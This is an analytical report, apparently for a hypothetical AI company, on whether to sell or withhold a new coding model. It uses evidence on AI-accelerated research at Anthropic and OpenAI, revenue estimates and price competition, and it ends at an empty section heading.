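Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. Here σ describes how easily thinking can replace computing power, for instance when a clever design makes nine out of ten experiments unnecessary. If σ is above 1, the threshold for r stays at 1. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold depends on the weight of chips in research. At a weight of one half, r would have to exceed 2, higher than every central estimate in the table above. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling and the feedback loop fades, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI.

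Whitfill and Wu used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. If companies responded by shifting their budgets heavily towards chips, that would suggest that chips and researchers can replace each other. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

They then counted the experiments a company could run on models close in size to its best one, instead of counting its chips. Each such experiment takes more computing power as models grow, so a company with ten times the chips may not be able to run any more of them than before. This version of the estimate gave a σ of about zero, which would rule out an explosion.

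We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training. This assumption does no harm if the true ratio was a different constant, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The result near zero is more at risk because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

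The disagreement is largely about whether experiments have to be big. Better algorithms let researchers do more with the same chips, so experiments on small models need fewer and fewer chips. But if an idea has to be tested at close to full size, and full size means a large share of the company's chips, better algorithms don't allow any more tests. A model that could predict better than people can, from small experiments, what will work at full size would loosen this limit a lot. Whitfill and Wu assume no improvement of this kind. Marlow can check whether its own model has this ability by having it forecast the results of past large runs from the small runs that came before them.

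The historical estimates of r also have a problem, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson gives an invented example in which a design called mixture of experts saves 10% of the computing power in a small run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. If a developer discovers such an algorithm and then uses a thousand times more computing power, the estimates attribute the gain to the algorithm, even though it partly depends on the extra chips, which a software-only loop wouldn't have.

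Davidson expects the error to be small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only months old, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. But r is so close to the threshold that even small corrections matter. In another invented example, correcting for the growth in chips lowers a year's algorithmic progress from about threefold to 2.5-fold. If research effort grows 2.4-fold per year, that correction lowers r from about 1.3 to under 1.1.

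Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A company with a fixed number of chips would look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many it would find.

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, but he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers use most of their chips to find out which algorithms work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

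### The case for ordinary work over research

Epoch AI argues more broadly that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. It estimates that public and private research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half. The US also spends roughly 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies capture only part of the value of their research because others copy it, so they have less reason to use AI for research than the research's value to society would suggest. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will earn more by automating office work than by building brilliant AI researchers.

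Epoch AI also expects research to be hard to automate. It judged that only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others involve things like handling tissue samples and directing studies. By the time AI can do all 14 tasks, it will be able to do most other jobs.

This is good evidence about research in general but weaker evidence about Marlow. Unlike scientists who handle tissue samples, AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer, much of it in code, which makes their jobs unusually easy to automate. Events since Epoch AI published its argument are also some evidence against the idea that ordinary jobs would be automated first. Models write most of the code at the big AI companies, but nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their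 firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

The main reply is that the order in which jobs are automated matters more than how much money each kind of work brings in. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that, by 2030, AI would at least match the best human experts in every field. If that is right, the quickest way to automate office work is to automate AI research first. Most of the money would still come from ordinary jobs, as Epoch AI says, but it would go to whichever company had the best automated researcher a year or two earlier.

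Patel's argument depends on progress in AI research carrying over to other work, and it may not. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, without getting much better at messier jobs. Some of these gains also run out quickly. If a program uses a chip at half its maximum speed, making fuller use of the chip can at most double the program's speed. Marlow could use its lead this way and end up with a cheaper training process but a model that customers find no more useful than the old one.

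### How much of this fits into four months

Marlow has about four months before its rival catches up, which leaves little time for a feedback loop to build up. If algorithms normally improve threefold per year and the model speeds up research by a factor of 1.6, Marlow's software becomes 1.8 times as good in four months, compared with 1.4 times without the model. Even if every improvement goes into use at once and AI does all the research, the feedback makes research only 6% faster by the end of the four months, using the earlier values for an r of 1.2. Even with an r of 2, it makes research about 40% faster. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the initial speed-up, which depends on p.

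The answer changes if progress is already much faster than the historical average. At tenfold per year, the highest estimate above, the feedback alone would make research 14% faster by the end of the four months with an r of 1.2, and about 2.6 times as fast with an r of 2. There are signs that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of that, so it isn't an estimate of algorithmic progress. But it suggests that Marlow should use its own figures from the past six months here, and treat the published averages as a lower bound.

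## Checking the estimate against measurements inside AI companies

The formulas use guesses about how researchers spend their time to predict a speed-up. Marlow's directors can compare those predictions with what happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had such a model and each opened some of their records in autumn 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes how a small METR team examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team, which put in the combined hours of two or three full-time employees, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of what it studied, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,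 2026), also includes Anthropic's analyses of AI speed-ups and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are those with a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

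The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, dated from the day most employees could use them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

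That interval is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, which affects how many points a model gains by solving the hardest ones. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The newest models also solve nearly every task in some benchmarks, which leaves few hard tasks to tell them apart.

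When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

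So far AI mainly helps people do research. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, along with key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make it hard for outsiders to verify METR's conclusions, but said that publishing the details could help competitors speed up.

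METR disclosed some other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The evaluators don't seem to have been hoping for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR raised its estimate after seeing the hidden evidence, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible. Still, the 80% figure is an informed guess, and Marlow should give it much less weight than the finding that progress sped up.

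In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress reaches twice its normal speed by the end of 2026. METR's figure is for overall progress, so Marlow has to convert it before comparing the two. If computing power supplies half of normal progress and its growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast as normal for the overall pace to double. That would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario, which reaches that speed in January 2027. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, algorithms would be improving only 1.6 times as fast as normal, and Anthropic would be behind the scenario.

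Anthropic was selling its models throughout this period. The doubling is evidence that in-house use helps, but Marlow can't use it to estimate what it would gain by refusing customers. At twice the old pace, Marlow would make eight months of progress in four months, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can get a gain of that size while selling its models.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

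Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, argues that for the pace to double, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. By Cotra's estimate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers now get perhaps ten days of work done in each day.

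Staff estimates look similar. Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A tenfold gain is hard to get from programming alone. With a fixed mix of work, even instant programming would make researchers ten times as fast only if they used to spend at least 90% of their time programming. Either AI at Anthropic already does a lot besides programming, or researchers have changed how they work, or one of Cotra's steps overstates the labour required. The most doubtful step is the equal weighting of labour and chips. If labour matters more than chips, a much smaller gain would be enough.

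Staff surveys have had problems before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, including what they were asked and how long they spent answering.

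Records of code are more objective but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to that figure, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In every model, coding agents alone sped researchers up more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, described in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), suggests that the disagreement matters, because AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of software releases far less.

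### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains data on how its research organisation used coding agents up to mid-August. For each human workday, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays. Until June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures running time. It doesn't mean research became three times as fast. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. If OpenAI replaced its model with one that did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.6, even though the researchers would be better off.

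Spending is a similar measure. In mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If each of Marlow's 1,000 technical staff used $2,400 a day for 250 days, the yearly total would be $600 million at list prices. Serving the model costs Marlow less than that, but if its chips are fully booked and customers are waiting, it gives up roughly the list price in revenue. The spending doesn't show that the research is worth the money, because researchers don't pay for the AI themselves.

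OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. The company's computing power had grown a lot too, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures do.

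The most useful figures for Marlow measure how often agents finish a task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

A simple example shows how much time that rise could save. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher starts again by hand. At the March success rate, the average time is 179 minutes, which saves only a minute. At the October rate it is 137 minutes, a speed-up of 1.3. But if instructing and checking take 100 minutes, the researcher still loses time on average at the October rate. The example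 understates the benefit of using an agent in one respect, since a researcher can often rescue a failing agent with a hint. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one intervention.

In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rate is lower than the measured one. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. They may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have started handing over harder work, which would hide some of it.

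Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users. The 79% figure helps fill the gap in evidence that Chan and colleagues noted about how well AI can watch over a large run. The 25% figure is a reason not to treat programming as a single skill that a model has or lacks. To sell its model, Marlow needs this kind of code to serve customers. If the model has the same weakness, Marlow can't count on it to free the engineers who would build that system.

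### What the head of Codex said

In September 2026 the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said that the company's unreleased Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage and had moved plans forward by six months.

Such a manager sees things that a benchmark can't measure, such as which projects the team now attempts and which it has stopped worrying about. The statement is decent evidence that people at OpenAI value having a model before their competitors have it. It also supports one part of the case for a delay, since this advantage shrinks once rivals can buy the same model.

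It is much weaker evidence about the size of the gain. Six months off an 18-month plan is a speed-up of 1.5, while six months off a one-year plan is a speed-up of 2, and software plans are often wrong by that much. The Codex team builds a software product, so it probably spends more of its time programming than a research team does. Someone who sells coding agents also has a commercial reason to praise the next model. Marlow's directors will hear similar claims from their own managers, and should ask which plan moved, when the team wrote it, and what else has changed since.

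### When developers misjudged their own speed

The best reason to distrust testimony comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and decided at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

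The slowdown is poor evidence about today's models, because the developers had early-2025 tools, knew their projects extremely well, and were few in number. Their misjudgement is still relevant, because they had just done the work and were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all. A better model doesn't make its users better at noticing how long they spend waiting for it and correcting it. Users may well be right that today's models help, but they are less likely to be right about how much, so the agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the 12-fold polls is weak evidence.

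METR then began a larger trial with newer tools. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) reported about 40 developers and 300 tasks so far. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result ruled out zero effect. By then the design had started to fail because some developers wouldn't submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing. METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and studies of the records developers leave as they work.

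In May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two days, but the project may hardly need the chart. Much of an apparent 12-fold gain could be time saved on work that adds little value.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

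Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, reaching it requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible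 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

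The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic's statement is therefore a forecast, and Marlow shouldn't count it as a measurement that confirms METR's. Anthropic and METR may also use different baselines. METR compared the present with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, METR's 1.9 would become about 1.6, still below the threshold.

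A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose a risk early, since investors can sue over one it didn't disclose, so the timing of the disclosure is a poor guide to when research sped up. The forecast still matters, because Anthropic has seen the evidence that METR couldn't publish. But Marlow can't use another company's expectations to estimate how much its own model is helping its researchers this month.

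### How Marlow can measure its own gain

Marlow could run a small trial within a few weeks, while its engineers prepare the model for sale. These precautions would deal with most of the problems above:

- Compare like tasks. Staff should list their tasks first, and a random draw should then decide which ones they do with the new model and which with the previous one. Using the old model as the comparison, rather than no AI, makes people less likely to hold tasks back. It also measures what the new model adds.
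- Count all the human time, including writing instructions, reading the output, correcting it and redoing failed work. Time that the agent spends running counts only if the researcher is waiting for it.
- Separate code written from research finished. Lines of code and agent-hours are easy to count, but Marlow should also count experiments that settled a question and improvements that went into a main training run. Epoch AI has a method for the step between, in which three AI models each estimate how many hours a code change would have taken a person, and the analyst takes the middle figure. Marlow should check some of those estimates against timed work.
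- Report results by kind of work. An average of 79% and 25% would hide the fact that the model can watch a training run but struggles with serving code.
- Ask staff for their own estimates before they see the timings. The difference shows how far to discount the next survey.
- Record chips and new hires alongside the results. If experiments double in a month when computing power also doubles, the model may have contributed nothing.
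- Vary the share of chips that research gets. Marlow could give some teams their normal allowance and others the larger one they would have if it turned customers away. Comparing them is the most direct way to estimate what withholding the model would gain, which none of the published figures measure.

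## Estimating what a sale earns and how far it replaces programmers

Marlow's trial would show how much extra research the company gains by turning customers away. The directors also need to know how much income the company would give up.

### A first estimate from programmers' pay

A customer will pay for a coding-capable AI if it costs less than the programming time it saves. We can therefore estimate what all sellers together could earn in a year from what employers spend on programmers:

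income = wage bill × share of tasks the AI can do × share of customers who adopt it × share of the saving that sellers can charge

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, with median pay of about $133,000, so the US wage bill is roughly $226 billion. For the share of tasks, Marlow can use OpenAI's figure of 46% for research tasks of two to four hours. For adoption, he can use Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day, though the true figure is probably higher by now. The share of the saving that sellers can charge is a guess. If it is a quarter, they earn 226 × 0.46 × 0.51 × 0.25, or about $13 billion a year.

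This estimate is too high because it ignores the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work. In the earlier example, that took 40 minutes, so a 46% success rate saved only 24% of the researcher's time. Using 24% instead of 46% lowers the estimate to $7 billion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

The real figures are much larger. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the filing for its share sale (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). By 31 October, its annualized revenue was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and its quarterly performance was nearly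 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

Those totals cover everything the two companies sell. Figures for coding products alone are less reliable. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than $10 billion at the end of April and $15.1 billion on 10 August. The August figure is an outside estimate by the data firm TickerTrends. In June, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) was still using $2.5 billion, though by DoNews's account the product was then earning over five times as much. Marlow should check the date of any such figure before using it in a business plan.

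The public figures for OpenAI's Codex are user counts. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February and about 20 million by late August, though some of the later counts include ChatGPT Work, a sister product for office tasks. In June, about a fifth of Codex users were office workers other than programmers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business with companies doubled in the third quarter.

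Anthropic and OpenAI together earn at a rate of $131 billion a year, more than half of what US employers pay software developers. The formula misses this partly because both companies sell worldwide and for work other than programming. It also misses programs nobody would have paid a programmer to write, so AI revenue can exceed programmers' wages. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day this autumn at list prices, more than four times the median US developer's daily pay. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

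Sellers can also overestimate what a sale earns. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth over $30 trillion. That would be more than half of the world's wages, which Patel puts at over $50 trillion a year. A market size like this can only be the first term of the formula, and sellers still have to multiply it by the other three.

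Marlow would get a small share of any of these totals. To earn $1 billion a year, it would need a thousand customers paying $1 million each. Anthropic, one of the two biggest sellers, had just over 1,900 customers of that size at the end of September. Large customers are also slow to start. In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says that start-ups adopt a tool like Claude Code many months before a large food company does, because the food company first needs legal, security and compliance approval. Claude Code's growth in spring 2026 shows that revenue can multiply within four months, but Anthropic already had the sales staff and the contracts.

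Some of the income may not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If Marlow screens its customers more strictly from the start, it should subtract a similar share from its forecast.

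### How competition lowers the price

Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours at the median US rate of about $66 an hour. The customer tries the model first and spends 40 minutes on instructions and checking. Marlow's model succeeds 46% of the time, so trying it first saves a net 43 minutes on average, worth about $47. No customer would pay more than that for an attempt. Suppose also that each attempt costs Marlow $10 to run.

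If no other model is on sale, Marlow can charge nearly $47 per attempt, which leaves a margin of about $37 over its $10 running cost. If the rival then sells a model that succeeds 35% of the time, an attempt with it saves 23 minutes, worth about $25. The rival can cut its price as far as its own running cost, which we assume is also $10, leaving the customer $15 better off. Marlow has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $32, and its margin falls to $22. Once the rival's model is as good as Marlow's, either company can win the other's customers by charging a dollar less, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $10 and Marlow's margin is almost zero.

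The sale therefore earns most while Marlow is ahead, which is also when it would most like to keep the model to itself. If Marlow sells at a rate of $1 billion a year and keeps $22 of every $32 after running costs, three months of sales earn it about $170 million. With the invented figures used earlier, withholding the model for three months gained 18 days of progress, so each day gained would cost Marlow about $9.5 million in lost earnings.

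Sellers do compete in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had passed seven million weekly users. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that, within hours, Anthropic extended its promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. For a subscriber who always hits the limit, the higher limit cuts the price per unit of usage by a third. Anthropic also says in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. That doesn't have to reduce the seller's margin, since a better model may need less computing power for the same task.

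Prices are still well above running cost. Nolan gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin as 19% in the second quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives 11% for the third. Both margins deduct research spending as well as the cost of serving customers, but not share-based pay. A chip shortage helps keep prices up, because a seller has no reason to undercut a rival if it can't serve the extra customers. In July, OpenAI was struggling to serve the customers it already had.

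The same shortage can make growth expensive. Before adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost far more than multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Marlow rents all its chips, so if customers arrive faster than it can arrange multi-year contracts, its running cost will rise while competition pushes the price down.

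### What else a sale brings

Selling a model reveals faults that customers run into. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours. The company then found that letting the model take in 372,000 tokens (word fragments) at once caused unexpected billing problems, so it lowered the limit to 272,000. It also withdrew an experimental setting that controlled how hard the model reasons. A company that never sold its model wouldn't have the billing problem, so Marlow shouldn't count every fault that customers report as a benefit of selling.

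The useful reports come from work that Marlow's own staff would never do. According to Anthropic's filing, NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for a rover on Mars. A mistake in such work might reveal a weakness that also affects research code, such as a tendency to misread units. Marlow's researchers might not have noticed it because their own projects rarely depend on reading units correctly.

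Marlow can also find the same weaknesses in bulk in usage data, if the contract allows it. Business customers usually insist that a seller not train on their code, and OpenAI and Anthropic promise this by default. Even without training on that code, Marlow could learn a lot from how long jobs run and how often customers abandon them. But asking for more data can reduce sales. Mowshowitz lists data retention for Claude Fable among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, along with unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI.

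Customers also form habits, though these seem fairly weak. Anthropic's filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. PitchBook points out that Claude Code has become part of the systems companies use to test and release software automatically, which companies are reluctant to rebuild. But TickerTrends put Claude Code's growth at 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August and Codex's at 20.8%. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has described programmers as early adopters who are excited to switch tools, which helps a newcomer like Marlow win customers but makes them harder to keep.

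Investors can check sales more easily than a claim about faster research. In November, Anthropic (2026) closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which is more than 18 times its annualised revenue. Investors were paying for more than sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's IPO filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Marlow could try to raise money on the promise of recursive self-improvement alone, but it would have to persuade investors with internal evidence that it doesn't want to publish, much as Anthropic redacted METR's report.

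### Using the AI to enter other industries

Marlow could also use the model to run other businesses, such as an accounting-software company or a trading desk, rather than sell it or limit it to research. Hanson's UberTool was supposed to end up doing this in most industries at once.

MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, an investor's newsletter, sets out the case for a developer using its model internally. A customer pays the developer's margin on every task, while the developer pays only the running cost. The developer also gets the strongest model first and doesn't limit its own usage. It can afford experiments that would cost an outside company too much, such as running an agent through 50 million tokens to produce one insight. The newsletter quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors that frontier AI might not always be available to everyone through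 metered access, partly for competitive reasons. He gave this as a reason for Meta to build its own models.

The case for keeping a model is strongest where an advantage disappears once others have it. If Marlow's model could predict how share prices react to company results, selling access would let other traders make the same trades, and prices would adjust before anyone earned much. Marlow would do better to trade on the predictions itself. Bookkeeping is different, because one firm's accurate books don't make another firm's less valuable.

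The argument against competing with customers is that specialised firms know their markets better. Airports could run their own coffee shops, but most rent the space to coffee companies. Suppose an accounting-software firm pays Marlow $3 million a year for a model that costs Marlow $1 million to run. If Marlow sold accounting software itself, it would spend $2 million less than the firm on the model. But the firm also spends $20 million a year on sales, support and keeping up with tax law. If Marlow had to spend 10% more than that to do the same work, the extra $2 million would cancel its advantage.

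Even the $2 million may not be real. If Marlow's chips are fully booked, every hour they spend on its own accounting product is an hour it could have sold to a customer. The model then costs Marlow $3 million too, in lost sales. MBI Deep Dives accepts that developers give up these sales, and bets that their staff are talented enough to make it worthwhile.

Entering an industry also turns a developer's customers there into competitors. They may move to the rival's model, particularly if they suspect Marlow learns from watching them. But a developer can still do business with its competitors. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users.

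So far, Anthropic has mostly expanded into products close to its own skills. Claude Code is a tool for programmers, and Claude Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, does office tasks across a customer's files and applications. According to the filing, Cowork's early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. In both cases the customer still runs the business and Anthropic supplies the agent. Marlow could probably build a similar product within its four-month lead, but it would struggle to learn tax law, hire a sales force and win accountants' trust in that time. Trading is quicker to enter because it needs no customers, but a model that programs well may not be good at predicting prices.

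### What "replace" means

The income also depends on whether customers use the model instead of programmers or alongside them. A company that cuts its programming staff can pay for the model out of the wages it saves, while one that keeps everyone has to believe that the extra software is worth the added expense.

Amodei told Patel that people had misunderstood the forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. They took it to mean that employers would need 90% fewer engineers, but Amodei called the two "worlds apart". Between those points, AI could first write all the code, then do 90% of an engineer's job, including setting up systems, testing and writing memos, and later do the entire job. Even then, Amodei says, engineers might have higher-level work, such as managing the models. Amodei does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually.

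Anthropic has gone a long way up this scale. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites the filing for its figure that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Yet Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and one of its researchers told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for its faster progress. So a company can hand over nearly all of its coding and still want more people. But Anthropic is growing rapidly, which makes it a poor guide to what a bank would do with the same model, because the bank may not have ten times as much software to write.

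### What has happened to programming jobs

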